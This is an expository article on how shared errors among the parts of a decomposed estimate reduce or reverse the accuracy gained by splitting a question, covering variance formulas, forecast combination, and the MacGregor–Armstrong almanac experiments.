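# Correlated errors in the parts of a decomposed estimate

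## How splitting a question reduces error, and what shared errors do to the gain

Decomposition means answering a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, estimating each and combining the answers. Cost analysts use it to price an aircraft item by item, and risk analysts use it to estimate the chance of a reactor accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves. In artificial intelligence, it is the basis of amplification, a proposal to get a strong answerer by having many copies of a weaker one work on the sub-questions. Decomposition is attractive because the parts are easier to estimate than the whole, and because an overestimate in one part may offset an underestimate in another. This offsetting is much less reliable when the errors share a source, such as a mistaken belief or a faulty data set used to estimate several of the parts.

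A standard example is estimating the number of piano tuners in a city. Few people have any idea of the answer, but most can make a fair guess at the quantities it depends on. A city of a million people has perhaps 400,000 households. If one household in twenty owns a piano, and each piano needs tuning once a year, the city needs 20,000 tunings a year. A tuner who does four a day on 250 days a year does 1,000, so the city has work for about 20 tuners.

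The answer to each part is a component estimate, and the tuner calculation has four: the number of households, the share with a piano, the tunings each piano needs in a year and the tunings one tuner can do in a year. Guessing "fifty" without doing the arithmetic gives a direct estimate. The recombination rule is the operation that turns the components into an answer. For the tuners, the rule is to multiply the first three components and divide by the fourth. Other questions call for a sum or a weighted average, or require every step in a chain to be right. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reserve "decomposition" for multiplication and call splitting into a sum "disaggregation" or "segmentation", but the wider sense is more convenient because the same algebra applies to both.

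Splitting a question can help because people often know more than their first guess draws on. MacGregor and Armstrong give the example of estimating the circulation of a proposed new magazine on raising exotic animals. Most people would say they have no idea, yet they would put the figure above 1,000 and below 100 million. Splitting the question lets them use that scattered knowledge, but each component also brings its own error into the answer. MacGregor and Armstrong therefore set three conditions for the method: the target is hard to estimate directly, people can estimate the parts better, and the errors in the parts do not have a strong positive correlation.

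Statisticians use two quantities to describe the size of errors across many questions, or across many people answering one question. Bias is the average error. Variance is the average squared distance of the errors from that average, and its square root is the standard deviation. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. An estimator can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, a clock that is always ten minutes fast has a bias of ten minutes and no variance.

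### Combining different parts and averaging repeated answers

Averaging twenty people's estimates of the number of piano tuners combines repeated estimates of the same quantity, whereas multiplying the number of households by the rate of piano ownership combines estimates of different quantities.

An average always lies between the lowest and highest estimates that go into it, so if all twenty people are 50% too high, their average is also 50% too high. A product can be further off than any of its factors. MacGregor and Armstrong warn that positively correlated errors "can be explosive" and give the example of two components that are each 20% too high, which make the product 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). Four factors that are each 50% too high give an answer about five times the true value.

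Much of the statistical work on shared errors comes from forecasting and survey sampling, where averaging is standard. Some of its reassuring conclusions don't hold for decomposition, even though the algebra is the same.

### A misconception inside one question, and over many

Within a single question, a misconception that affects two components gives each a fixed error. Calling these errors correlated isn't quite right, because one pair of numbers has no correlation. Suppose a piano teacher estimates the number of piano tuners. Her acquaintances mostly own pianos and look after them, so she puts both the share of households with a piano and the frequency of tuning 1.5 times too high. Because both errors are in the same direction, her product is 2.25 times too high.

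The errors in two components are correlated only across a set of estimates, in which either the people or the questions vary. If a hundred people answer the same question about pianos, the piano teachers among them will tend to overestimate both components, and those who have only seen a piano on a stage will tend to underestimate both. The two errors therefore rise and fall together across the hundred people. The same happens if one piano teacher answers a hundred different questions. Her components are too high for pianos, but for farm vets, if she has always lived in a city, she may put both the number of farms and the number of visits per farm too low. Her errors move together across the hundred questions, although on each question she simply has a bias.

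Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, write this down exactly for repeated answers by one language model to Fermi questions, the family of rough-estimation problems to which the piano tuners belong. The error of answer k to question j is

e_jk = μ + c_j + u_jk

where μ is the model's average error over all questions, c_j is the further error that all its answers to question j have in common, and u_jk is what remains for the single answer. If the c_j have variance A over the questions and the remainders have an average variance B, then the correlation between two answers is ρ = A / (A + B). Once the question is fixed, c_j is a constant. The remainders can then be wholly unrelated to each other while every answer is wrong by the same large amount. The same bookkeeping serves for the components of a split question, if k numbers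 the components instead of the repeated answers and c_j stands for the misconception that bears on all of them.

The constant μ does not affect ρ, because correlation measures how errors vary together around their averages. If someone estimates every component of every question at exactly 1.5 times its true value, that habit adds nothing to the correlation, but every four-factor product is about 5 times its true value. A low measured correlation is therefore weak evidence that a decomposition is safe, unless someone has also checked the bias.

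### The variance of a recombined estimate

Let n errors each have variance σ², and let each pair have correlation ρ. To get the variance of their sum, subtract the averages, square the sum and multiply out. The result has n squares, which average σ² each, and n(n − 1) cross-products, which average ρσ² each. Adding them gives

variance of the sum = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The statistician Maurice Kendall sets out this derivation in his foreword to *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, a manual by Kish, Groves and Krotki (1975). He adds that if the variances are equal but the correlations differ, ρ can stand for the average correlation over all pairs.

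The standard deviation of the sum is σ√n when the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and nσ when they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), because then no errors cancel. The whole benefit of cancellation is that the standard deviation grows with √n rather than n.

Products follow from sums through logarithms, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. An estimate that is twice too high has a base-10 log error of about +0.3, and one that is half the truth has an error of −0.3. Take a quantity that is the product of four factors, and let each factor have a log error with standard deviation 0.3, so that a typical miss is a factor of 2. The formula then gives these typical errors for the product:

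| Error correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the log error | Typical error of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | a factor of 4 |
| 0.26 | 0.80 | a factor of 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | a factor of 9 |
| 1 | 1.20 | a factor of 16 |

Now let the same person's direct estimate have a log error with standard deviation 0.8, a typical miss by a factor of about 6. With independent errors, splitting the question is clearly worth the trouble. With a correlation of 0.5 it does harm. The two methods tie where 4 × 0.09 × (1 + 3ρ) = 0.64, which is at ρ ≈ 0.26. In general, if the direct estimate has standard deviation τ, the break-even correlation is

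ρ* = (τ² / nσ² − 1) / (n − 1).

If the direct estimate has a standard deviation below σ√n (0.6 in the example), splitting increases error even when the component errors are independent. If it is above nσ (1.2 in the example, a typical miss by a factor of 16), splitting reduces error even when all four component errors are identical. Correlation determines which method is better only between these limits, where the direct guess is mediocre and the components look only somewhat better.

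Finer splitting makes the result more sensitive to correlation. Suppose the estimator breaks the same quantity into eight factors instead of four, and knows each well enough that the product would still have a standard deviation of 0.6 if the errors were independent. There are now 28 pairs of errors that could be correlated instead of 6, and the break-even correlation falls from 0.26 to 0.11.

Bias adds to the error from variance described above. In logarithms the biases of the factors add, so a bias of μ shared by all n factors contributes (nμ)² to the mean squared error. Suppose the errors in the example's four factors are uncorrelated, but each factor is 1.5 times too high on average. The root mean squared log error then rises from 0.60 to about 0.93, which is a factor of 8 instead of 4. This increase is nearly as large as the one caused by a correlation of 0.5.

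Negative correlation would increase the gain from splitting, and MacGregor and Armstrong call it desirable. With four equal errors, the lowest correlation that every pair can share is ρ = −1/3, at which the errors cancel completely. It is hard to see how an estimator could produce negative correlation on purpose. *Combining Forecasts* (2020) reports that in forecast averaging, a related field, negatively correlated errors are rare and positive correlations almost universal.

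### Sums of many parts

Sums deserve separate treatment because people tend to trust them more. If a total has a hundred items, it seems that the errors must wash out. Let the n parts be of equal size, each with a relative error of r. Dividing the standard deviation of the sum by the size of the total gives

relative error of the total = r √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n).

As n grows, the relative uncertainty of the total shrinks towards r√ρ, which is zero only if ρ = 0. If each part is uncertain by 30%, a hundred independent parts give a total that is uncertain by 3%. At a correlation of 0.2, the total's uncertainty is 13.7%, and going from a hundred parts to a thousand reduces it only to 13.4%.

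Analysts of large public projects routinely face this problem. Smart (2014), in *Robust Default Correlation*, gives the example of an estimate with 100 cost elements whose true correlation is 20%. An analyst who assumes zero correlation will understate the standard deviation of the total by about 80%. By the formula, the true standard deviation is √(1 + 99 × 0.2), or about 4.6, times the analyst's figure. Smart also describes one source of the correlation. Analysts often model the cost of systems engineering as a function of hardware cost, so an error in the hardware estimate carries over into the systems engineering estimate.

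Correlation affects how far the actual total may be from the expected total, but not the expected total itself. *Correlation between Cost Elements*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, therefore says that correlation matters to an organisation that budgets for the 80th percentile of possible costs and matters much less around the 50th. When the parts of an estimate share errors, their sum can be a good central guess even if the range around it is far too narrow.

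### Averages and the effective number of estimates

For an average of N estimates of one quantity, divide the sum by N and therefore its variance by N². The variance of the average is σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N. Independent estimates would give σ²/N. So the N correlated estimates are exactly as accurate as a smaller number of independent ones, namely

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

However large N becomes, this never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand estimates are worth fewer than two independent ones.

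The expression comes from survey sampling, where interviewers save on travel by questioning several people in the same neighbourhood. Because neighbours resemble each other, this multiplies the variance by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of people interviewed per neighbourhood and ρ is the correlation between them. Lynn and Gabler (2005), in the journal *Survey Methodology*, cite Leslie Kish's textbook *Survey Sampling* (1965) for this factor and note that it holds when all the neighbourhoods contribute equally many people and everyone has the same chance of selection. With 50 interviews per neighbourhood and ρ = 0.10, a case that Kish and colleagues work through, the factor is 5.9, so the 50 interviews are worth about eight and a half independent ones. Even with ρ = 0.01, they are worth only about 34.

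Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, extended the idea from samples to information sources in general. They modelled the joint distribution of the sources' errors, focusing on the normal distribution, and showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones. They called the resulting limits on precision "remarkably low". Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, gives a similar equivalence for experts who state probabilities, though in some cases he can only put bounds on the equivalent number of independent experts.

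Real forecasters can come very close to that ceiling. In *Combining Economic Forecasts*, Clemen and Winkler (1986) studied four leading econometric models' predictions of US national output (GNP) for 1971 to 1982. They computed the correlation between the errors of each pair of models, for nominal and real output at four time horizons. All 48 correlations were between 0.82 and 0.96. By the formula, four forecasts with errors this correlated are equivalent to between 1.03 and 1.16 independent forecasts.

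Their figures also allow a rough test of the theory. For nominal output one quarter ahead, the six correlations average 0.86, so the formula predicts that the mean squared error of the four-way average should be about 10% below that of a typical single model. The four models had mean squared errors of 18.9 to 21.6, with an average of 20.1. The simple average of their forecasts had a mean squared error of 18.2, which is 10% lower. Four independent and unbiased forecasts of equal quality would have given a 75% reduction.

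Clemen and Winkler tried to correct for known correlations with the textbook method, which estimates all the variances and correlations from past errors and computes the weights that would minimise the variance of the combined forecast's error. It did badly. With correlations this high, a small mistake in estimating them changes the weights greatly, and some of the weights go negative. In the most striking case, with only five past quarters to estimate from, the four forecasts of growth ran from 3.3% to 8.5% and the truth was 6.8%, but the weighted forecast was −9.0%. Across all their comparisons, the plain average had a mean squared error 17.6% lower than the textbook method did with twenty past quarters. Knowing that errors are correlated is evidently not enough to subtract the shared part. *Combining Forecasts* recommends reducing the correlation at the source, by using different data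 or different methods.

The effective number applies to averages and is misleading when applied to the parts of a question. At ρ = 0.5, four estimates of one quantity are equivalent to 1.6 independent estimates, so asking four people is still slightly better than asking one. Four factors at ρ = 0.5 can't be treated as 1.6 factors, because the product needs all four, and the correlation raises its typical error from a factor of 4 to a factor of 9. Adding equally good estimates of the same quantity never increases the variance of their average, while adding parts can increase the variance of a product without limit.

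### Rules under which shared errors cancel or help

So far a positive correlation has only done harm. That is a property of sums, products and averages. For a difference between two quantities with equally uncertain estimates, the cross-products enter with a minus sign:

variance of the difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

At ρ = 1 the errors cancel completely. The same is true of a ratio in logarithms. Suppose an estimator wants to know how many times more piano tuners one city has than another, and uses the same wrong figure for piano ownership in both. The figure drops out of the ratio, even if it is wrong by a factor of ten. Someone with poor absolute estimates may therefore still make good comparisons, provided the shared error is the same on both sides.

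Many rules both multiply and divide components. The piano-tuner calculation multiplies three components and divides by a fourth. If all four have log errors of equal variance and every pair has the same correlation, the three pairs among the multiplied components add to the variance, and the three pairs that involve the divisor subtract the same amount. The typical error is therefore a factor of 4 at both ρ = 0 and ρ = 1, whereas for a product of four components it reaches a factor of 16 at ρ = 1. Dividing also reduces the effect of a common bias. If every component is 1.5 times too high, the number of tuners comes out 2.25 times too high, compared with about 5 times for a product of four. Real correlations are unlikely to be this even, so the effects will rarely cancel exactly, but how much a shared error matters still depends on where each component enters the formula.

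A weighted average of different parts behaves much like an average of repeated estimates. For example, someone might estimate a national rate by averaging regional rates, weighted by population. If the weights are correct and add up to 1, averaging reduces the independent errors in the regional rates, but an error common to all of them carries over to the national rate in full.

Some questions, such as a proof, a long calculation or a chain of instructions, split into steps that must all be right rather than quantities to add up. Here shared failures raise the chance of complete success. If two steps are each right 90% of the time, both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases when their failures are independent, and in 90% of cases when they always fail together. For two steps of equal accuracy p, the chance that both are right is p² + ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between their failures.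 Over ten steps that are each right 90% of the time, the chance of complete success is 35% with independent failures and 90% if the steps always fail together.

At given step accuracies, correlated errors raise the chance that every step succeeds, because the same number of failures falls in fewer attempts. But a misconception that lowers the accuracy of every step lowers that chance. Correlation also lowers the chance of success when a system needs only one of two parts to work. If a pump and its backup are each 90% reliable, at least one works 99% of the time when their failures are independent, and 90% of the time when they always fail together.

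Majority voting is the usual way to average answers that are right or wrong instead of too high or too low. Three voters who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, produce a correct majority in 89.6% of cases, and adding more such voters brings the figure closer to 100%. The gain is smaller when voters share some errors. Suppose a shared misconception leads all the voters to the same wrong answer on one question in ten, and on the other nine each is right, independently, with probability 8/9. A single voter still scores 80%, but three score about 87%, and no number of voters can exceed 90% because voting can't correct an error they all make.

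Majority voting can also make shared errors worse. If a question is misleading enough that each voter has only a 40% chance of getting it right, and only two answers are possible, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and a very large majority is almost certainly wrong. For numerical answers, changing the rule for combining them doesn't remove a shared error either. As Fortuna and Bertalanič point out, if every answer shifts by the same amount, the mean, the median and the trimmed mean (which discards the extreme answers) all shift by that amount too. An error shared by every answer therefore stays in the result unchanged. Reducing it requires information from outside the answers, for instance from recalibrating against questions with known solutions, or changes to the estimators themselves.

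## Estimating almanac quantities from their factors

Whether component errors cancel depends on what people believe about the parts. Researchers have tested this with questions whose answers are in an almanac. They ask one group for the whole quantity and another for its parts, recombine the parts by arithmetic, and compare the two groups' errors. They usually measure error by the error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate divided by the truth and the truth divided by the estimate. An estimate that is three times the truth has an error ratio of 3, as does one that is a third of the truth.

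### Early results in favour of splitting

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested 151 students at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. They randomly assigned half of each class to answer direct questions and the other half to answer questions about the parts. Two of the researchers and another professor had broken the questions into parts without knowing the true answers. They chose parts about which people had fairly good general information, and relied heavily on percentages, which can't exceed 100.

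The table gives the parts and the median error ratios. The three figures in some cells come from three groups of about 50 students. The first group did not get the questions on families and postcards.

| Quantity | Parts | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| US families | population; average family size | 1.3, 1.4 | 1.3, 1.2 |
| High-school dropouts in a year | population; share in education; share of those in high school; share of those dropping out | 5.3, 5.4, 5.9 | 2.2, 2.3, 6.0 |
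| Packs of Polaroid colour film used in a year | population; family size; share of families with cameras; share of those with a Polaroid; packs per Polaroid owner; share of film that was colour | 21.1, 10.2, 5.1 | 2.1, 7.0, 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco grown in a year | population; for cigarettes, pipes, cigars and chewing tobacco, the share of users, daily use and number of units per pound; share exported | 103.2, 18.0, 9.0 | 2.1, 7.4, 5.7 |
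| Postcards sent to a Philadelphia radio contest | local population; share in high school; share of those taking part; cards per participant | 831.3, 351.0 | 147.8, 184.7 |

Splitting did worse in only one of the 13 comparisons and significantly better in nine. It was especially good at preventing very large errors. On the tobacco question, 64% of direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of split answers.

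The size of the gain from splitting is much less certain than its direction. For tobacco, splitting reduced the median error by a factor of about 49 in one group and 1.6 in another. Most of that difference comes from the direct guesses, whose median error ratio ranged from 9 to 103 across groups of similar students.

Armstrong and colleagues expected splitting a question to help partly because the errors in its parts "should tend to compensate for one another". But they report errors only for the recombined answers, so their results can't show whether any improvement came from errors cancelling or from the parts being easier to estimate.

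A second study, *Structuring Knowledge Retrieval* by MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988), used 16 similar problems, such as estimating the value of cars imported into the United States in a year, and its results also favoured splitting. By the early 1990s, the method was seen as widely useful and low-risk.

MacGregor and Armstrong doubted this and reanalyzed both data sets. From the 1988 study they selected six problems whose answers had more than seven digits and on which people disagreed widely. Splitting reduced the median error ratio on these from 99.3 to 3.0. On five other problems, including the numbers of US physicians and marriages, the answers were smaller and people largely agreed. Splitting raised the error ratio on these from 1.8 to 2.3. On three problems with large numbers from the 1975 study, splitting reduced the ratio from 18.0 to 5.7.

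MacGregor and Armstrong calculated the 1988 figures by averaging each group's estimates on a logarithmic scale and then comparing the average with the truth. One person's overestimate could therefore offset another's underestimate. The 1975 figures describe individuals, whose errors were not offset in this way, which may partly explain why the gains there look smaller.

### The 1994 experiment

MacGregor and Armstrong's explanation was that people have no feel for very large numbers. Their own example was the 1975 article, which as first printed gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. Later papers repeated the figure without anyone questioning it. If their explanation is right, splitting an estimate should help when it replaces an unfamiliar large number with manageable ones, and only under their three conditions: the target is hard to estimate, the parts are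 easier, and the errors in the parts have no strong positive correlation.

For the new experiment, MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through advertisements in the University of Oregon's student newspaper and randomly assigned them to direct or split questions. The participants made 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. The researchers classed six as extreme, meaning seven digits or more, and the other four had at most four digits. The error ratios below are geometric means, which are averages taken on a logarithmic scale.

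| Quantity | True value | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the US in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| US auto accidents in a year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 |
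| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| US bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six extreme problems and worsened them for three of the other four. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain on extreme problems as "approximately a 20-fold improvement", but they got this number by subtracting one error ratio from the other, and dividing is more natural for ratios. In the two middle cases among the six, trousers and wheat, the direct error was 1.7 and 6.6 times the split error, so the typical improvement was closer to three- or fourfold.

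The gains for area, accidents, wheat and the coin problem were each statistically significant, while those for trousers and shoes could easily be due to chance. The losses for presidents and bank failures could also be due to chance, so the evidence that splitting harms estimates of ordinary quantities comes largely from the problem about Argentine immigrants.

The average error ratio of 1.86 reported for accidents is inconsistent with the paper's figures on the spread of the answers. According to those figures, a quarter of the split estimates were at or below about 1.2 million and a quarter were at or above about 63 million. Since the true value is 24.1 million, those two quarters alone would make the average error ratio at least 2.7. Either ratio would still be a great improvement on 93.

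For six of the problems, MacGregor and Armstrong compared how widely people disagreed about the parts and about the whole. By this measure, the parts were easier to estimate than the whole for the coin, the presidents and the wheat, and splitting improved the estimates for two of those three. For *TV Guide*, bank failures and Argentine immigrants, the parts were no easier, and splitting made all three estimates worse. The ease of the parts predicts these results slightly better than the size of the answer does, though six problems are very few.

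Even when splitting helped, it mostly reduced enormous errors to large ones. Over all ten problems, 9.0% of the split answers were within 10% of the truth, compared with 10.9% of the direct answers. Participants had expected about a third of their answers to be that close.

### The Argentine immigrants

The true number of Argentine immigrants was 2,800 a year. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from about 2,000 to 20,000, while the middle half of the decomposed estimates ran from about 4,000 to 550,000.

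One of the parts was the population of the United States, which MacGregor and Armstrong had assumed people would know. They were surprised to find the median estimate wrong by a factor of 1.97. For bank failures, which also used the population, the median was wrong by a factor of 1.42. But misjudging the population explains little of the increase in error. Even if it always made the answer worse, correcting it would only reduce the error ratio from 46.77 to about 24, which is still nearly five times the ratio for direct guesses.

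MacGregor and Armstrong give two reasons for the failure. The parts were no easier to estimate than the whole, "nor were the errors independent". They support the first reason by showing that people disagreed about each part as much as they did about the whole, but they give no correlation between the errors in any two parts, for this problem or any other.

The spreads allow a rough check for correlated errors. The middle half of the estimates covered a tenfold range, both for each part and for the direct guesses. If the logarithms of the estimates are roughly normally distributed and the parts are independent, the variance formula for products gives an expected range for the recombined answers of about 54-fold with three parts and 100-fold with four. The actual range was about 138-fold, which would require an average correlation of about 0.26 with three parts, but only 0.05 with four. Parts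 this hard to estimate would therefore produce most of the widening even if their errors were uncorrelated.

Wider disagreement explains only part of the error, because the split answers were also far too high. At least three-quarters of them exceeded the truth. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between their quartiles is about 47,000, or 17 times the true value, compared with about 6,300, a little over twice the true value, for the direct guesses. If the split answers had been just as spread out but centred on the truth, their typical error ratio would have been about 18 instead of 47.

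A plausible cause is that splitting replaced a small number with a calculation involving an extreme one. The United States had about 260 million people, so 2,800 immigrants are roughly one for every 90,000 residents. If the calculation starts from the population, the other parts must multiply to that tiny fraction. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to overestimate very small numbers, just as they underestimate very large ones. Small language models are similarly biased towards middle magnitudes on Fermi questions.

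Suppose the number of Argentine immigrants in a year is split into the population, that year's immigrants as a share of the population, and the Argentine share of those immigrants. Someone who rarely thinks in fractions below 1% might answer 1% for both shares. The product is then 26,000, over nine times too high. Both answers sound reasonable, and both are too high for the same reason. The 1994 results are compatible with a shared error like this, but also with one badly overestimated part and no shared error.

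### Telling shared errors from hard parts

To decide between these explanations, a researcher would need each person's estimate of every part and each part's true value. The researcher could then check whether people who overestimated one part also tended to overestimate the others.

A further test would be to shuffle the answers, multiplying one person's population figure by a second person's immigration rate and a third person's Argentine share. Shuffling leaves each part as hard and as biased as before but breaks the link between each person's errors. Correlation across people between the errors in the parts would explain the spread of the real products if the shuffled ones were much more tightly grouped, but not if they were just as widely spread.

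Shuffling can't reveal a misconception that everybody has, because the second and third persons' answers reflect it too. To detect one, the researcher has to compare the average answer to each part with the true value. If the averages are all too high, the errors may have a common cause or may just happen to be in the same direction. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by correcting a single belief. For example, half the participants could first see how small such shares are for another country. If their answers to several parts all improved, that would be good evidence of a shared error.

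MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that forecasters ask people how much they know about the target, and test uncertain and important questions on about 20 people. Splitting the estimate is worth considering if the top quarter of direct guesses averages seven digits or more. The forecaster should then compare how widely people disagree about the whole, the parts and the recombined answer, and stay with direct estimates if those vary least. This advice doesn't include a direct check for correlation.

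That comparison would catch some correlated errors, since correlation widens the spread of a product. It would miss an error common to everyone, which shifts all the answers without spreading them out. Agreement can therefore be misleading, as the estimates for athletic shoes show. Splitting narrowed the range of the middle half of the answers from a hundredfold to about twelvefold, but at least three-quarters of the split answers were more than double the truth, and the typical error barely improved.

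### From underestimates to overestimates

In the 1994 problems, the midpoint between the quartiles of the direct guesses was too low for eight of the ten quantities. As with Argentine immigrants, splitting raised the midpoint for every quantity except the number of presidents, although the change for *TV Guide* was negligible. The midpoint for bank failures rose from about 800 to 11,000, compared with a true value of 4,004. For men's trousers, it rose from 10 million pairs to about 630 million, compared with a true value of 124 million.

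This suggests another explanation for why splitting helped with large numbers. People's direct guesses at them were much too low, so a method that raises estimates would help even if it did nothing to make errors cancel. It would make estimates worse where the direct guess was already about right or too high, as it was for the number of Argentine immigrants. The size of the target is a reasonable guide to when to split if splitting helps by avoiding unfamiliar numbers, but if it helps by adding an upward bias to a downward one, the gain is partly luck.

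An experiment that MacGregor and Armstrong cite found the same shift more directly. In *Divide and conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked people for probability distributions over almanac quantities. Each person gave a median and extreme values, such as a figure they thought the truth had only a 1% chance of exceeding. One group judged the quantities directly, another estimated parts that the experimenters had chosen, and a third devised its own parts and way of recombining them.

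Splitting the question did not significantly change the accuracy of the medians or how well the stated probabilities matched the outcomes, but it reversed the direction of the errors. People who judged directly tended to underestimate, and the truth was often above the value they had given only a 1% chance of being exceeded. People in both groups that split the question tended to overestimate, and the truth was often below their 1% lower limit.

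This counts against the idea that a competent split is enough. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, Henrion and his co-workers gave participants the correct US population, so the trouble with the population in the 1994 experiment can't explain the failure here. MacGregor and Armstrong also report that participants found the parts easier than the whole, which evidently does not guarantee better answers. The experimenters' splits were not to blame either, because people did no better or worse with their own. The reversal could have come from a shared tendency to overestimate the parts, since the biases would add up in logarithms, or from a large bias in one part.

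A third experiment from the same year is more favourable to splitting. Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993) found it more accurate for three quantities of at least eight digits, one of them the 1986 sales of a drugstore chain in Hawaii. MacGregor and Armstrong cite this result in support of their rule about extreme values. All three quantities were large, so the experiment doesn't show whether splitting would have made estimates of small ones less accurate.

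### Later reviews and tests

MacGregor's 2001 review chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, still recommends decomposition for highly uncertain quantities, such as those in the millions or in unfamiliar units, but warns that multiplication is "especially sensitive to correlated errors in component values". Adding up segments is safer. If two regional sales forecasts are both 20% too high, their total is also 20% too high, whereas multiplying two factors that are each 20% too high gives a result that is 44% too high.

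The accuracy of a decomposed estimate also depends on the facts people put into it. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, trained people to construct their own calculations for checking an answer they had been given. The participants learned to build complete and useful calculations, but wrong facts in them could seriously bias the result. A mistaken belief is therefore harder to correct than a badly designed formula, because training people to split questions well does not change the belief.

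Few studies have tested the method directly. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found only a few comparisons between split forecasts and those of a control group that judged the whole. One was a 1990 study by Edmundson, in which people made better forecasts when they judged the trend, seasonal pattern and random variation of a series separately. The review also cites a warning from Goodwin and Wright that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if the extra questions tire people out.

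*Decomposition by Causal Forces* (Armstrong, 2005) comes closest to a later test of the idea that splitting an estimate helps only under stated conditions, though it uses historical data instead of almanac guesses. Armstrong made 800 forecasts from series such as airline revenues and highway safety records. Splitting reduced the typical percentage error by more than half for nine series that wholly or partly met the conditions for his procedure, and had little effect for three that did not. This supports choosing carefully when to split, but forecasts from long data series provide little evidence about the errors people make when they have to guess every factor from memory.

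## One person judging a probability through its conditions

The almanac experiments mostly multiplied their parts, which lets errors compound. A probability can come from a gentler calculation. Suppose the organiser of an outdoor concert wants the chance that it will sell out (A), and thinks this depends on whether the day is dry (B). She can judge how likely a sell-out is in each kind of weather and average the two answers, weighted by the chance of each:

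P(A) = P(A|B)P(B) + P(A|not B)P(not B).

The conditional probability P(A|B) is the chance of A if B is true. If she puts the chance of dry weather at 0.5, and the chance of selling out at 0.8 on a dry day and 0.4 on a wet one, the overall chance of selling out is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Decision analysts call this conditioning. One person supplies every number, as in amplification with a single human at every node, so any mistaken belief she has about the band affects both conditional probabilities.

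### The random error of a recombined probability

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, analysed conditioning with a model from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. The model treats each stated probability as the person's true judgment plus a random error. Her true judgment is the average answer she would give if she could face the question afresh many times. It reflects only her own opinion, which may be far from the facts. Ravinder and colleagues expressed the random error of the recombined probability in terms of the components, and calculated the percentage by which splitting the question changes the error.

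The algebra is short. Write p for P(B), a for P(A|B) and c for P(A|not B), and let each judgment have an error e. The person judges only P(B), and P(not B) follows as 1 − p. Substituting the judged values into the formula and subtracting the correct answer leaves

error = p·e_a + (1 − p)·e_c + (a − c)·e_p + e_p(e_a − e_c).

The last term multiplies two small errors and hardly matters. If the three errors are independent, then

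variance ≈ p²σ_a² + (1 − p)²σ_c² + (a − c)²σ_p².

If each of the organiser's judgments has a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance of the combined estimate is 0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0.0016 = 0.0066, so its standard deviation is 0.081. If a direct judgment of the sell-out also has a standard deviation of 0.1, conditioning reduces the random error by 19%, even though none of the parts is easier to judge than the whole.

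The gain depends on the condition she chooses. If the chance of dry weather were 0.9, nearly all the weight would fall on one conditional probability, and the error would be 0.099. The gain also disappears if the weather matters too much. With conditional probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, most of any error in the chance of dry weather passes into the answer, and the total error rises to 0.107, which is worse than judging directly. But a condition that matters this much may also make the conditional probabilities easier to judge. If she could judge each of them with an error of 0.05, the total error would fall to 0.087, and most of what remained would come from her uncertainty about the weather.

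Armstrong similarly called for balance when splitting a total into two segments. One of the conditions he set in 1985 was that the segments should be about equally important, as Cho (1992) reports in *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*.

### When the errors move together

Independence is the least plausible of these assumptions when one person makes all the estimates. If the organiser has just read a glowing review of the band, she will probably raise her estimates for dry and wet days alike. If the errors in the two conditional probabilities have correlation ρ, the variance increases by 2p(1 − p)ρσ_aσ_c. At a correlation of 0.8, this term is 0.004, and the standard deviation rises from 0.081 to 0.103, slightly worse than the direct judgment. The two methods have the same standard deviation at a correlation of 0.68.

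Her error about the weather could also be part of the pattern. On an optimistic day, she may overestimate both the chance of sunshine and the chance of selling out in any weather. These are the results for the same example:

| Correlation between the errors | Standard deviation of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.081 |
| 0.8 between the two conditional probabilities | 0.103 |
| 0.8 between every pair of the three judgments | 0.130 |
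| −0.8 between the two conditional probabilities | 0.051 |

The negative correlation in the last row is plausible. Someone who thinks about dry and wet days side by side may exaggerate the contrast, judging 0.9 and 0.3 where her considered opinion is 0.8 and 0.4. With equal weights, those errors cancel exactly. Conditioning might therefore produce the negative correlation that is hard to get in other decompositions, but an experiment would need to test whether people do exaggerate this way.

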